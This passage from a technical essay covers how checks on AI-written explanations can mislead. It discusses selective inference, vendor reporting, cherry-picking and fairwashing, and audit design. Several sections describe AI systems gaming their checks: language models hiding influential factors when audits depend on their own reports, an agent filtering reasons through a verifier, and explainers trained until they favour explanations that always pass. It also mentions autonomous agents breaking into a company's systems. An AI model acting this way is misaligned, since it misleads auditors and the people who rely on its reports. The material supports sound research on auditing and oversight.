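This calculation works like the hospital one, but with a more complicated selection event. A score of at least eight corresponds to $\mathcal{Z}$, and a score of at least nine corresponds to the part of $\mathcal{Z}$ at or above $r_{\text{obs}}$.

Shida and colleagues ran the test on simulated data in which no feature mattered, with 10,000 datasets in each of ten settings. At a nominal 5% significance level, the selective test gave false positives 4.6% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 14% to 26% for the ordinary test. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplied each p-value by 1,530 to cover every possible selection, gave false positives at most 0.04% of the time but missed many real effects.

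They then drew small samples from real datasets and recorded how often each test declared a selected feature significant. Four of their eight comparisons show the range:

| Data | Test | 20 cases | 40 cases | 60 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of abalone | Selective | 21% | 44% | 59% |
| | Bonferroni | 3% | 15% | 33% |
| Strength of concrete | Selective | 18% | 40% | 61% |
| | Bonferroni | 1% | 13% | 40% |
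| Cooling load of buildings | Selective | 76% | 92% | 94% |
| | Bonferroni | 2% | 61% | 98% |
| Quality of white wine | Selective | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| | Bonferroni | 0% | 1% | 3% |

The selective test did much better than Bonferroni with small samples, but Bonferroni did slightly better when the signal was strong and there were 60 cases. These rates measure power only if the selected features are relevant, which nobody can verify with real data. They also depend on an assumed noise level.

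A small p-value from this test doesn't mean that the feature has an effect of its own. Shida and colleagues show that two correlated features can share the same null hypothesis, even when their Shapley scores differ. If age were correlated with blood pressure, and only blood pressure affected the outcome, age could still come out as significant. The test also concerns how the features relate to the outcome in the data. To test what a subject model relies on, the outcome would have to be the model's own output, but the method assumes that the outcome contains random noise, and a deterministic model's output has none.

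Deriving the selection event used to require an expert for each new procedure. AutoSI, a 2026 method by Katsuoka and colleagues, derives it from the code. As the selection procedure runs, the software records every comparison that affects the result and calculates how far the data could change before that comparison came out differently. Katsuoka and colleagues used it to test features selected by a lasso whose penalty was chosen by a cross-validated measure of fit. This case involves inequalities of degree twelve, which earlier exact methods could not handle.

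Their experiments also show why the selection event should include no more than necessary. On a dataset about aircraft wings, their test declared 84% of the tested features significant, compared with 65% for Bonferroni. When they conditioned on every step of the computation, instead of only on which features it selected, the rate fell to 4%. Both versions of the test control false positives, but conditioning on every step discards nearly all the information in the data.

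### When the correction doesn't work

Conditioning requires knowing the selection rule. If the hospital's pass mark had been seven instead of eight, the p-value for a score of nine would be 0.12, and with a pass mark of nine it would be 1. If an engineer tried several pass marks and chose eight because the results looked good, the rule actually used does not appear in the code. Similarly, Shida and colleagues note that if an analyst tests the highest-scoring of the selected features, instead of one picked at random, the calculation has to include that choice.

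Selection is harder to correct for when the explainer writes free text after seeing the data. In the hospital example, the explainer wrote each rule before the trials, so the correction was easy and only had to account for the pass mark. But an explainer that describes a neuron after reading the passages that activate it most strongly, or revises a rule after seeing which predictions failed, has used the data to write the claim. The selection event is then the set of all datasets that would have led it to write the same sentence. This set can't be described by a short list of inequalities, and if the explainer samples its words at random, the same data can produce a different sentence each time. AutoSI requires a deterministic procedure built from basic arithmetic and comparisons, which excludes ordinary text generation.

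Researchers have extended selective inference to some transformers, the type of network behind language models, but those tests concern which parts of an input a network attends to. Nishino and colleagues say graph transformers contain operations that their method can't easily handle. *Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps* (2025) proposes a method that doesn't need an explicit description of the selection event. Such methods could widen the range of usable procedures. However, a pipeline that calls a large language model thousands of times for one p-value would probably take more computation than running fresh trials.

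Selection is even harder to correct for when a person makes it. A researcher who reads 20 passing explanations and publishes the one that makes the most sense has used a rule that she probably couldn't state and certainly couldn't repeat on thousands of simulated datasets. Simultaneous intervals are still valid if she can list all the candidates and the explainer wrote them before the trials were run. Testing the chosen explanation on fresh trials is valid in any case.

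No correction for selection helps if the check measures the wrong thing. For example, the p-values from saliency tests are easily mistaken for evidence that an explanation is faithful. Miwa and colleagues test whether a region of a scan differs from the same region in a healthy person's scan, not whether the network used that region to reach its answer. If the network were replaced with a simple rule that marked every bright pixel, the same method could still give a valid and very small p-value for a tumour.

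Nishino and colleagues state that their guarantee holds for any training data, even badly flawed data. This is a strength when testing whether a pattern in the input is real, but it also means that a result can be significant even if the network learned the wrong thing. Fresh trials have the same limit, since they would not have removed the clue that Chen found in a test of neuron descriptions.

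## What to report, and what an outside auditor can verify

A corrected interval depends on the selection rule, but a clinician who reads one passing explanation knows neither that rule nor how many candidates failed. The people who run the software know both or could find them in their logs. If they published the right figures, readers could start to answer the three questions about a selected explanation. An outside auditor would still have to check whether the figures are true and whether the software chose explanations the way its owner describes.

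### A reporting list, with an invented example

Suppose a vendor's software explains a subject model's decisions for 1,000 patients. For each patient, the explainer proposes an edit to the record, and the check tests whether the edit changes the model's answer. The software makes up to five attempts and shows the first one that passes. The table lists what the vendor should report. All the figures are invented.

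| Item | Vendor's entry (invented) | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Draws per case | Up to 5 per patient, 2,745 in total | A pass on the fifth attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first |
| Stopping rule | Stop at the first pass and show it; fixed before the first patient | Nobody can correct for selection without the exact rule |
| Pass rate | 400 of 1,000 first attempts (40%) | Shows how much the check removes |
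| Coverage | 700 of 1,000 patients (70%) | Retrying raises coverage but lowers precision |
| Cases with no pass | 300 patients, most with several moderate risk factors | The model may decide differently for the patients who are missing |
| Random unfiltered sample | First attempts for 200 random patients, 35% faithful | Shows how reliable the explainer is without the check |
| Fresh test | 644 of 700 displayed edits changed the answer again (92%) | Exposes passes that were luck |
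| Blind audit of the check | It passed 24 of 130 unfaithful explanations (18%) and 56 of 70 faithful ones (80%) | Shows how much a pass raises the odds that an explanation is true |

The report also has to define "faithful". In this example, auditors write 20 similar records for each explanation, without knowing whether it passed the check. They count the explanation as faithful if it correctly predicts the subject model's answers on at least 18 of the records.

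The pass rate should come from first attempts, which count every patient once. Of the 700 displayed edits, 400 passed on the first attempt, 150 on the second, 80 on the third, 45 on the fourth and 25 on the fifth. Dividing 700 passes by all 2,745 attempts gives only 25.5%, because patients who are hard to explain get more attempts, up to five each. First attempts also provide the unfiltered sample without generating more edits. A best-of-*k* pipeline can get the same sample by picking one of the *k* candidates at random.

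The audit has to include explanations that failed the check. In the sample of 200 first attempts, 80 passed and 120 failed, and the auditors found 56 of the passes and 14 of the failures faithful. If they had examined only the passes, they would have known that 70% were faithful, but not whether the check had raised that share. A check that passed everything would give the same 70% if the explainer were faithful 70% of the time. In this sample, 35% of all first attempts were faithful, so the check doubled the share.

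That 70% applies only to first attempts, but the clinician also sees edits that passed later, so the vendor needs to audit the displayed explanations too. Suppose 61 of 100 chosen at random are faithful, with a 95% interval of 51% to 70%. A clinician needs this figure to decide whether to believe the explanation on the screen, and needs the 35% if they will work on a ward without the check. The fresh test can't replace either figure. Only 8% of the displayed edits failed when the vendor reran them, but 39% of the audited explanations were unfaithful, so most of the unfaithful ones had not passed by luck.

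The 18% false-pass rate holds only for this explainer. A better explainer may make mistakes that are harder to catch, as Iyengar found with code, and one trained to pass the check may learn to exploit the check's weaknesses.

### Two published examples

Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner (2026) carefully documented their filter in *Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets*, though they studied software that samples candidate drug molecules, not explanations. They tested the software on four kinds of randomly generated artificial problem and discarded degenerate ones, such as those where the settings under study made almost no difference. The filter rejected nothing for two kinds and accepted 22.8% of problems of the kind it rejected most often. A usable problem of that kind took 4.39 attempts on average and 60 in the worst case.

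Beside this figure, Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner report a run without the filter, in which 25% of the first problems drawn would have passed. The two estimates agree because every attempt draws a new problem from the same source. In the hospital example, the two estimates differ, 25.5% against 40%, because the software retries the same difficult patients. They add that their results describe "a population of problems we selected". Since the filter kept problems on which their settings had an effect, a reader needs the acceptance rate to judge how general that effect is.

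The other example, Klymenko's *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026), concerns explanations directly. It describes a system for industrial monitoring in which conventional detectors decide why a sensor reading looks odd and a language model explains the decision to an operator. Six automatic rules check each explanation. For example, it must name the cause the detectors chose, and every number in it must appear in the evidence. Across four language models, 1,296 of 1,300 explanations passed. All four failures came from a missing bracket.

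Klymenko then rated 50 accepted explanations himself. He judged 46 faithful to the decision and its evidence, and found an unsupported claim in five. The four he judged unfaithful all came from one mid-sized model, which had written 20 of the 50. He judged all ten of the smallest model's explanations faithful, but eight of them only restated the definition of the cause.

These ratings estimate precision among passes at 92%. They do not directly measure the false-pass rate, because Klymenko rated no rejected explanations, but the pass rate puts a bound on it. If 8% of the 1,296 accepted explanations were unfaithful, that is about 104, and the rules can have stopped at most four others, so they passed at least 96% of the unfaithful explanations. The sample is small, with a 95% interval for the unfaithful share of 2% to 19%, but even the low end implies that the rules passed almost nine in ten.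 The accepted explanations were mostly faithful because the models, whose instructions stated the rules, usually wrote faithful ones. Klymenko says that the rules check form and not meaning. He values them because they guarantee that no explanation can name a cause other than the detectors' choice, whichever model writes it.

He was the only rater, and had built the system. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, also relied on one author, but hid the scores and the check's verdicts from him or her. Their check was supposed to reject AI rewrites of research papers that changed the meaning, and it passed 70.5% of paragraph edits. The rater found all 59 edited papers and all 20 single edits in the audit valid. An audit of *n* random items that finds no errors still leaves room for an error rate of up to

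$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

at 95% confidence, which is 5% for 59 items and 14% for 20. For a different kind of edit, the deletion of a piece of evidence, six of 20 accepted items were invalid. A single error rate for the whole check would have hidden this difference.

Yang and Wang also had a second language model recheck some of the items. The rater judged 30 items that had passed the main check but failed the second one, and found 13 invalid and one uncertain. Reviewing disagreements is an efficient way to find false passes, but it doesn't show how common they are, because it leaves out every invalid item that passes both checks.

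### Switching the criterion after seeing the candidates

The figures in such reports mean little if the provider chose explanations by a rule other than the one it declares. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give an example in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. A bank rejects Alice's loan application, and Bob, who runs the bank's model, tells her that she would have been accepted if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but she would also have been accepted if she had identified as male. Bob had said that he preferred explanations that change fewer features, but he showed her the longer one to hide that the decision depended on gender.

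Their definition starts from the set of explanations that the declared procedure can produce. For an applicant $x$, this set contains the output of every declared explanation method $A$ for every declared model $f$:

$$\mathcal{E}(x)=\{A_f(x)\mid f\in\mathcal{F},\,A\in\mathcal{A}\}$$

The stated criterion ranks the set of explanations, and a fixed rule breaks ties. The explanation shown is *cherry-picked* if it does not rank first, whatever the motive. If a bank declares that it shows the top-ranked explanation but shows another one, the choice is cherry-picked whether or not it hides anything.

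A provider can evade the definition by changing the criterion. In another example by Hinns and colleagues, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is rejected, and the bank finds five edits that would get her accepted:

| Edit | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| B | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
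| C | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| D | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| E | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the criterion is the fewest changed features, the bank reports edit A, which reveals that gender matters. A bank that wants to hide this can look at the table, pick edit C, and then announce that its criterion is the smallest distance. This distance scales income and age to run from 0 to 1 across the table and counts a change of gender or job as 1. Edit C has the smallest distance by 0.019. Both criteria are standard, and edit C is a true statement about the model. Hinns and colleagues call this concealment *omittance* because the provider leaves out the criterion it really used.

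### What audits of 10 and 100 cases found

One experiment tested how well an auditor could detect selective reporting of explanations, using census records and a model that predicts income. An explanation program ran with ten random seeds and produced up to ten candidate edits to each person's record. The provider secretly avoided edits that changed sex, marital status or relationship. The auditor had the code, the model and every seed, which is the most access an auditor could realistically get, and could rerun the declared procedure to check whether the reported explanation came first.

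When the provider claimed to choose the closest edit, the auditor found explanations that were not the closest. When the provider claimed to choose the edit with the fewest changed features, an audit of the first ten people found no discrepancies, but an audit of the first 100 found eight.

If 8% of cases contain a discrepancy, ten random cases will include none 43% of the time, so the small audit was not especially unlucky. An auditor would need 36 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one discrepancy. Even the larger audit may have missed most of the cases where the provider avoided sex, because counting changed features produces many ties. Whenever an edit that left sex unchanged altered no more features than the best edit that changed it, the provider could choose the first and still comply with the declared criterion. The report should therefore also state how ties are broken,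 and how the provider chooses when several candidates pass a pass/fail check.

Random variation hides the choice from an auditor with less access. Hinns and colleagues varied the random seeds of the model and of the explanation program, and compared 100 pairs of runs on the same 500 people, each with one run that used the ban on sensitive edits and one that didn't. In 25 pairs, the run with the ban changed fewer features on average, so it looked better on the usual measure of quality. An auditor who didn't know the seeds could not have identified the manipulated runs from their scores. Switching between versions of the explanation program made more difference than changing the seeds.

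They also prove that cherry-picking can be undetectable. The proof assumes that the provider might have used any conceivable model, explanation method and criterion. Any explanation could then have come from the procedure, so an auditor can never rule out that a better one existed. In most real audits, the auditor knows at least roughly what kind of model the bank uses, so the experiments are better evidence of how hard detection is in practice. But a milder version of the problem remains with any large set of candidates, because an auditor can prove cherry-picking by producing one better explanation but can rule it out only by searching the entire set.

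Knowing the type of model can help an auditor detect a false report. Suppose a bank says that its model is linear, but its explanations show that earning more than €50,000 helps applicants of one gender and hurts those of the other. No linear model of income and gender behaves like this, so the report must be false. This check catches a bank that misdescribes its model, but not one that merely chose edit C.

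Hinns and colleagues conclude that prevention is more promising than detection, and end with advice for four groups:

- Developers of explanation software should let users control every random seed and remove hidden sources of randomness.
- Providers should make their explanations reproducible and disclose the full procedure, including the computing budget. They should state the budget as a number of evaluations, because a time limit gives different results on different hardware.
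- Auditors should rerun the declared procedure and test how sensitive it is to seeds and settings. A match shows only that the procedure could have produced the explanation, and not that the provider tried nothing else.
- Regulators should agree on a standard procedure for each field, such as banking.

Where randomness is unavoidable, they recommend a list of seeds declared in advance or a fixed method of combining results over several seeds.

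### An honest winner can be atypical

Hinns and colleagues treat each random seed as a separate explanation method. A best-of-five pipeline therefore has up to five admissible explanations, and showing the highest-scoring one is not cherry-picking if that selection rule is disclosed. The explanation shown may still be very unlike the explainer's usual output, as it was for the neuron whose five candidate descriptions Choi and colleagues published.

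Under this definition, a more representative choice can also count as cherry-picking. If a database that promises the top-scoring description had instead shown that neuron's middle one, which ranked third and scored 0.08 rather than 0.86, that would have been cherry-picking. A report therefore needs evidence both that the declared rule was followed and that the explanations shown are representative. An auditor can check the first by rerunning the pipeline, and the random unfiltered sample shows what is typical. Hinns and colleagues also regard representativeness as a central concern, and say that nobody can assess it reliably from the explanations alone.

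### Fairwashing

Edit C at least told the applicant something true. In *fairwashing*, a provider presents an explanation that makes a model look fairer than it is, and the explanation is often false. Typically, the provider builds a simple model that imitates the real one's decisions and offers that simple model as the explanation. Hinns and colleagues point out that many such imitations fit about equally well, so the provider can choose the one that treats groups most equally.

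Suppose a bank's model unfairly rejects 4% of all applicants, all from a minority that makes up 10% of the total. An imitation that accepts these applicants and otherwise copies the model agrees with it 96% of the time. Testing the imitation on new applicants won't expose the deception if average agreement is just as high. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) found in experiments that fairwashed explanations like this one generalised to people whose data wasn't used to build them, and also transferred to other models. An auditor who measures agreement separately for each group has a better chance of detecting the deception, because agreement is 60% for the minority and 100% for everyone else. However, every imperfect imitation fits some groups worse than others, so a gap alone doesn't prove intent to deceive.

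Selection can also happen earlier, when a developer chooses which model to explain. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes searching through many models for one that is accurate and gives the explanation the developer wants. For features vulnerable to this, a guided search was on average three times as fast as random sampling. Every explanation of the chosen model could still be faithful and follow the declared procedure, and the reporting list above would not reveal the search. A developer that compared several models should therefore also report how many it tried and how it chose.

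The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises proofs that fairwashing is possible even when a model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations produced afterwards and doesn't inspect the model itself.

### The auditor's sample and access

If an auditor examines only explanations that mention gender, the vendor has a reason to avoid mentioning it. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this incentive for a model that reports how strongly each factor influenced its answer. The auditor estimates a factor's influence by altering it several times and counting how often the answer changes, then penalises the model by the squared difference between its report and that estimate.

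Suppose altering a factor changes the answer half the time, and the auditor tries three alterations. Because the resulting estimate is noisy, even an honest report of 0.5 incurs an average penalty of 0.083 when checked. If the auditor checks only factors that the model calls important, a report of zero incurs no penalty because it is never checked. If the auditor chooses factors without looking at the report, a report of zero incurs an average penalty of 0.333 when checked, so the model does better by reporting honestly. In experiments where the payoffs were spelled out, five commercial language models almost always switched between hiding factors and reporting them truthfully as the audit rule changed.

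Zhang and colleagues recommend making a small share of audits independent of the report. The minimum share depends on the noise. If every factor resembles the one above, the share has to exceed a quarter before honest reporting is better than reporting nothing. With 30 alterations per factor, about 3% is enough. For the same reason, the auditor should draw the random sample in the hospital's report, and should do so before reading the explanations.

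The auditor must also know that the answers come from the model in use. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes comparing the answers given to auditors with a second, trusted source. For a hospital, this could be the decisions recorded in patients' files. The source can contain errors. If it conflicts with honest answers at a rate $q$ and with manipulated ones at a rate $p$, and the company manipulates a share $\gamma$ of its answers, the overall rate of conflict is

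$$\gamma p+(1-\gamma)q$$

If $q$ is 5%, $p$ is 95% and a tenth of the answers are manipulated, the conflict rate is 14%. An auditor who compares 100 answers and raises the alarm at ten or more conflicts will wrongly accuse an honest company 3% of the time and catch the manipulating company 91% of the time.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much each of these resources helps an auditor. In one simulated audit, the auditor had to decide whether a developer had reported a model's real response to a query or its response to a different input, and access to the model's internal activity was decisive. For estimating how differently a model treats two groups, the number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more than internal access. These tests used small classifiers. If the pattern holds for explanation pipelines,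 an auditor could estimate a pass rate without seeing inside the model, but would need deeper access to tell whether the vendor had tampered with the evidence.

### Full disclosure or commitment in advance

The most thorough report would include every candidate, score, prompt and seed. Readers could then apply their own criterion and compare edit A with edit C. For the 1,000 patients above, this would mean publishing 2,745 edited medical records, which no hospital could do without first removing identifying details. Companies also resist giving access because it can expose trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have extracted training data from models and copied their abilities just by sending queries. However much a vendor publishes, nobody can tell from the log whether there were other runs.

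Committing to a procedure in advance takes less work. Before the first case, the vendor publishes its procedure or deposits it with a regulator, including the model version, the instructions to the explainer, the number of draws, the stopping rule, the criterion, the tie-breaking rule and the seeds. The vendor then can't look at five edits and choose the criterion that favours one of them. Anyone with access to the record can also use the selection rule to calculate a corrected interval.

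The seeds matter as much as the rest of the selection procedure. Suppose the explanation chosen by best-of-five selection mentions gender 60% of the time. A vendor that can quietly rerun the selection with new seeds has a 78% chance of getting an explanation that avoids gender within three runs, and a 92% chance within five. Each run is reproducible and follows the declared criterion, so an auditor who repeats the reported run won't detect the earlier ones. If the vendor fixes the seeds before the patients arrive, it can't have tried them on those patients' records. For a test set that already exists, the auditor should choose the seeds.

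Reproducing a run requires technical details that are easy to omit. Yang and Wang first scored their edits with calculations at reduced numerical precision, and the rounding error was larger than the differences they wanted to measure. At full precision, a second processor reproduced the score changes almost exactly. If a commitment had named the model but not the number format, an auditor could not have told rounding error from manipulation.

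A vendor can also commit to a bad procedure. It could declare that its software never proposes changes to gender, and every explanation would then be the top-ranked one under a rule that hides discrimination. Hinns and colleagues observe that such a rule may even improve the usual quality scores, because the software has fewer possible edits to search. Because they assume a sound procedure in their definition, they want regulators to set standards instead of leaving the choice to each provider. Commitment also burdens honest vendors, who have to announce a new version whenever they fix a fault.

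The two approaches work better together. The vendor can publish its procedure and summary figures, keep the full log private, and let an auditor open randomly chosen cases and rerun them. If the vendor departed from its procedure in 5% of cases and rerunning a case always revealed a departure, checking 59 random cases would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. The auditor would need more freedom than investigators had in one recent case. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

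## How a check becomes something to optimise

In most of the pipelines described so far, the check discards rejected explanations without changing the explainer. If the verdicts influence later explanations, through search or training, the system is optimising the explainer to pass. Goodhart's law, in its popular form, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original point about monetary policy in 1975. For an explainer, the law implies that pass rate and faithfulness may rise together for a while and then diverge.

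### Search without training

Search can create this pressure without changing the explainer's weights. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, had a language-model agent design small prediction models for six tasks, such as scoring loan applicants and predicting electricity prices. In each round, the agent chose the input features, the type of prediction model and its settings, and gave reasons for its choices. Software then tested the reasons by undoing whatever the agent had credited. For example, if the agent said a feature mattered, the software removed it, retrained the prediction model and measured how far accuracy fell.

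The score is the average fall. If the design has accuracy $Q$, and accuracy $Q_i$ after the software undoes reason $i$, then for $n$ reasons

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\,Q-Q_i)$$

Suppose the agent gives four reasons, and undoing them lowers accuracy by 4, 2, 0 and 0 percentage points. The score is the average, 1.5 points. If the agent leaves out the two reasons that made no difference, the score doubles to 3, and if it keeps only the reason with the largest effect, the score is 4. The design is the same in all three cases, but the reader learns less each time. If one of $n$ reasons makes no difference, dropping it multiplies the score by $n/(n-1)$.

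Whether the agent has much to gain from this depends on how heavily the search weighs the score. The search maximised accuracy plus the score times a weight $\lambda$. Lee and colleagues measure the influence of the second term with a *pressure ratio*, calculated over all the rounds of a run:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{average of }\lambda\times\text{score}}{\text{standard deviation of accuracy}}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the average score is 0.015, and the standard deviation of accuracy across designs is 0.03, the ratio is 0.05. In the original setup, it ranged from 0.007 to 0.089 across the six tasks, so the score had almost no influence on the search. That was partly because another rule in the software reduced $\lambda$ for less accurate designs. An absence of gaming in that setup would not have been evidence about the check, because the agent had hardly any incentive to game it.

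Lee and colleagues then raised the weight until the ratio reached 41.7 on one task and 63.7 on another. At the highest weight, the score changed which design ranked first in 72% of runs, sometimes lowering accuracy by 19 points. But the agent did not give fewer reasons. On the loan data, it averaged between 10.6 and 12.2 per round at every weight. It could give fewer, since it cut the number by 18% to 35% on four of the six tasks when the researchers explained the averaging and told it to shorten its lists.

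This result is only weak evidence that the check is robust. The agent saw its scores but not the number of reasons in its feedback, and no run lasted more than 38 rounds, so the agent had little chance to discover the trick. The incentive was also weaker than the formula suggests. When the agent named three or more features, the software removed a group of them together and counted a single fall, so leaving out a useless reason might not have changed the score.

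### Testing reasons before submitting them

In another experiment, the agent could use the check before it committed to an answer. It could list the available features in both groups of runs, but in one group it could also test the effect of removing a feature, up to four times per round. It did so three to four times per round on average.

Before giving the results, Lee and colleagues specified what selection would look like. If access to the check improved the agent's reasoning, a larger share of its reasons should pass while their number stayed about the same. If the agent was only discarding reasons that had failed, the share that passed should rise and the number should fall. They call the second pattern a *selection signature*. They also scored the final designs on data that the search had never used:

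| Task | Reasons per round, without → with access | Share verified | Score on unused data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicants | 12.4 → 11.7 | 40% → 50% | 0.034 → 0.016 |
| Breast cancer recurrence | 10.5 → 10.3 | 38% → 41% | 0.008 → 0.009 |
| Synthetic data, 500 features | 25.6 → 14.8 | 50% → 51% | 0.188 → 0.095 |
| Product descriptions | 17.6 → 12.6 | 54% → 49% | 0.069 → 0.024 |
| Butterfly photographs | 15.5 → 14.3 | 49% → 50% | 0.093 → 0.090 |
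| Electricity prices | 8.9 → 11.1 | 46% → 49% | 0.040 → 0.041 |

The signature appears on four of the six tasks, all but product descriptions and electricity prices. On the loan data, the share of verified reasons rose by 10 points while the score on unused data fell by half, so a team that tracked only the verified share would have recorded an improvement.

The evidence is thin, however. The study used one language model and three random seeds per condition. When Lee and colleagues ran an identical setup twice, the number of reasons differed by up to 11% and the verified share by up to 6 percentage points. Across the four tasks that showed the pattern, only the drop in reasons on the synthetic data and the rise in the verified share on the loan data exceeded these differences, so no task clearly showed both changes.

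The scoring rules may also explain part of the decline. For designs with ten features or fewer, the software capped each fall in accuracy at 0.02. All three winning loan designs in the group with access had eight features, so none could have scored above 0.02, however good its reasons were. The designs in the other group had enough features to avoid the cap, and they averaged 0.034. The cap did not affect the product descriptions, but their results varied too much between seeds to be conclusive.

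Even so, the experiment shows a problem with the reporting list in the previous section. If an explainer can run the check privately, its "first attempt" has already been filtered. The published pass rate then no longer measures how often the explainer's reasons pass when it writes them without the check, and the discarded reasons may not appear in any log.

### Training on the survivors

Training builds the effect of the check into the explainer's weights. Transluce did one round of this when it trained a new explainer on the winning neuron descriptions. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) repeated the process many times. They had the language model GPT-J write out its reasoning before answering each question, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the model on it, and started again with the new model. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct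 answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to that answer, and removed the hint before training. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for the same model fine-tuned on answers alone. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), later methods such as ReST follow the same pattern.

STaR checks only the answer. Worthless reasoning can therefore pass about 20% of the time on CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options, and half the time on yes/no questions. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied reasoning to get more passes, they also got more correct answers from incorrect reasoning. In arithmetic, the working that the model learned to write gradually became nonsense. The researchers left open how to filter out bad reasoning.

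The formula for the filtered distribution shows where such a loop leads. As before, $p(e)$ is the probability that the explainer writes explanation $e$, $a(e)$ is the probability that it passes, and $A$ is the pass rate. The survivors follow the distribution $p(e)a(e)/A$, so fine-tuning on them moves the explainer towards that distribution. Suppose a round of training is ideal, meaning that the explainer reaches it exactly. The next round multiplies each probability by $a(e)$ again, and after $t$ ideal rounds

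$$p_t(e)=\frac{p(e)\,a(e)^t}{\sum_{e'}p(e')\,a(e')^t}$$

With a deterministic check, $a(e)$ is 0 or 1, so raising it to a power doesn't change it. One ideal round then produces an explainer that always passes, and further rounds have no effect. With a noisy check, every round continues to favour the explanations that pass most reliably.

### Filtered imitation as reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on survivors looks like imitation of good examples, and nothing in the code has to mention the pass rate. Its first step nevertheless raises the pass rate as directly as possible. Write $\nabla$ for the gradient, the direction in which to change the explainer's weights to increase a quantity fastest. Since $\nabla p(e)=p(e)\nabla\log p(e)$,

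$$\nabla\log A=\frac{1}{A}\sum_e a(e)\,\nabla p(e)=\sum_e\frac{p(e)\,a(e)}{A}\,\nabla\log p(e)$$

The right-hand side averages the directions that make each passing explanation more probable. Fine-tuning on those explanations starts in exactly that average direction. Davis and Recht (2025) give this derivation in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same result as a theorem. Later steps on the same batch follow the gradient less exactly, because the explainer has changed since it generated those explanations.

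Ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, increases $A$ itself. Its gradient is $A$ times the gradient of $\log A$, so for a single case, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on passing explanations push the explainer in the same direction. A team that fine-tunes on passing explanations is therefore optimising the explainer to pass the check, even if it doesn't describe the procedure that way.

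When there are many cases, the two methods weight them differently. Maximising the average of $\log A$ gives each case a weight of $1/A$, so a patient with a 2% pass rate gets 25 times the weight of a patient with a 50% pass rate. A pipeline uses this weighting if it retries until every patient has the same number of passing explanations, and the ordinary weighting if it draws once per patient and trains on whatever passes. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the logarithm. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports large gains from emphasising hard cases, including up to 20 times better efficiency when a model's answers are later sampled and checked by a perfect verifier.

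Emphasising hard cases is riskier when the check is imperfect, because passes on hard cases are more often false. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, human experts and language-model judges re-examined passing solutions to maths problems. The share of false passes rose with the number of samples the model had needed, and the language-model judges underestimated that share.

### One explanation in a hundred

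Take the earlier explainer, whose explanations are faithful 10% of the time, with a check that passes 90% of faithful explanations and 20% of ordinary unfaithful ones. Now suppose that 1% of its explanations are unfaithful but always pass. In the hospital, such an explanation might set every value in the record to its healthiest level, which flips almost any diagnosis, and then credit the change to blood pressure alone. The remaining 89% are ordinary unfaithful explanations. If these percentages are each explanation's own chance of passing, ideal rounds of training give the following results:

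| Round | Faithful | Ordinary unfaithful | Always passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 89% | 1% | 28% |
| 1 | 32% | 64% | 4% | 46% |
| 2 | 64% | 28% | 8% | 71% |
| 5 | 85% | 0.4% | 14% | 91% |
| 10 | 78% | 0% | 22% | 92% |
| 20 | 55% | 0% | 45% | 95% |
| 30 | 30% | 0% | 70% | 97% |

Training works very well at first. Each round multiplies the odds of a faithful explanation over an ordinary unfaithful one by 4.5, so the ordinary unfaithful ones have almost disappeared by round 5. But the odds of a faithful explanation over one that always passes the check start at ten to one and are multiplied by 0.9 each round, so they fall below one to one by round 22.

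The pass rate gives no warning. If $\text{Var}_t(a)$ is the variance of the pass probability among the explanations that the explainer writes at round $t$, then

$$A_{t+1}=A_t+\frac{\text{Var}_t(a)}{A_t}$$

Under ideal training the pass rate never falls, because a variance can't be negative. In the example, the pass rate exceeds the faithful share by 18 percentage points at the start, 6 at round 5 and 67 at round 30. A team that audited the check at round 5 would find a much smaller gap than before training. An audit at the start could easily miss the problem too, since a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including no explanation that always passes.

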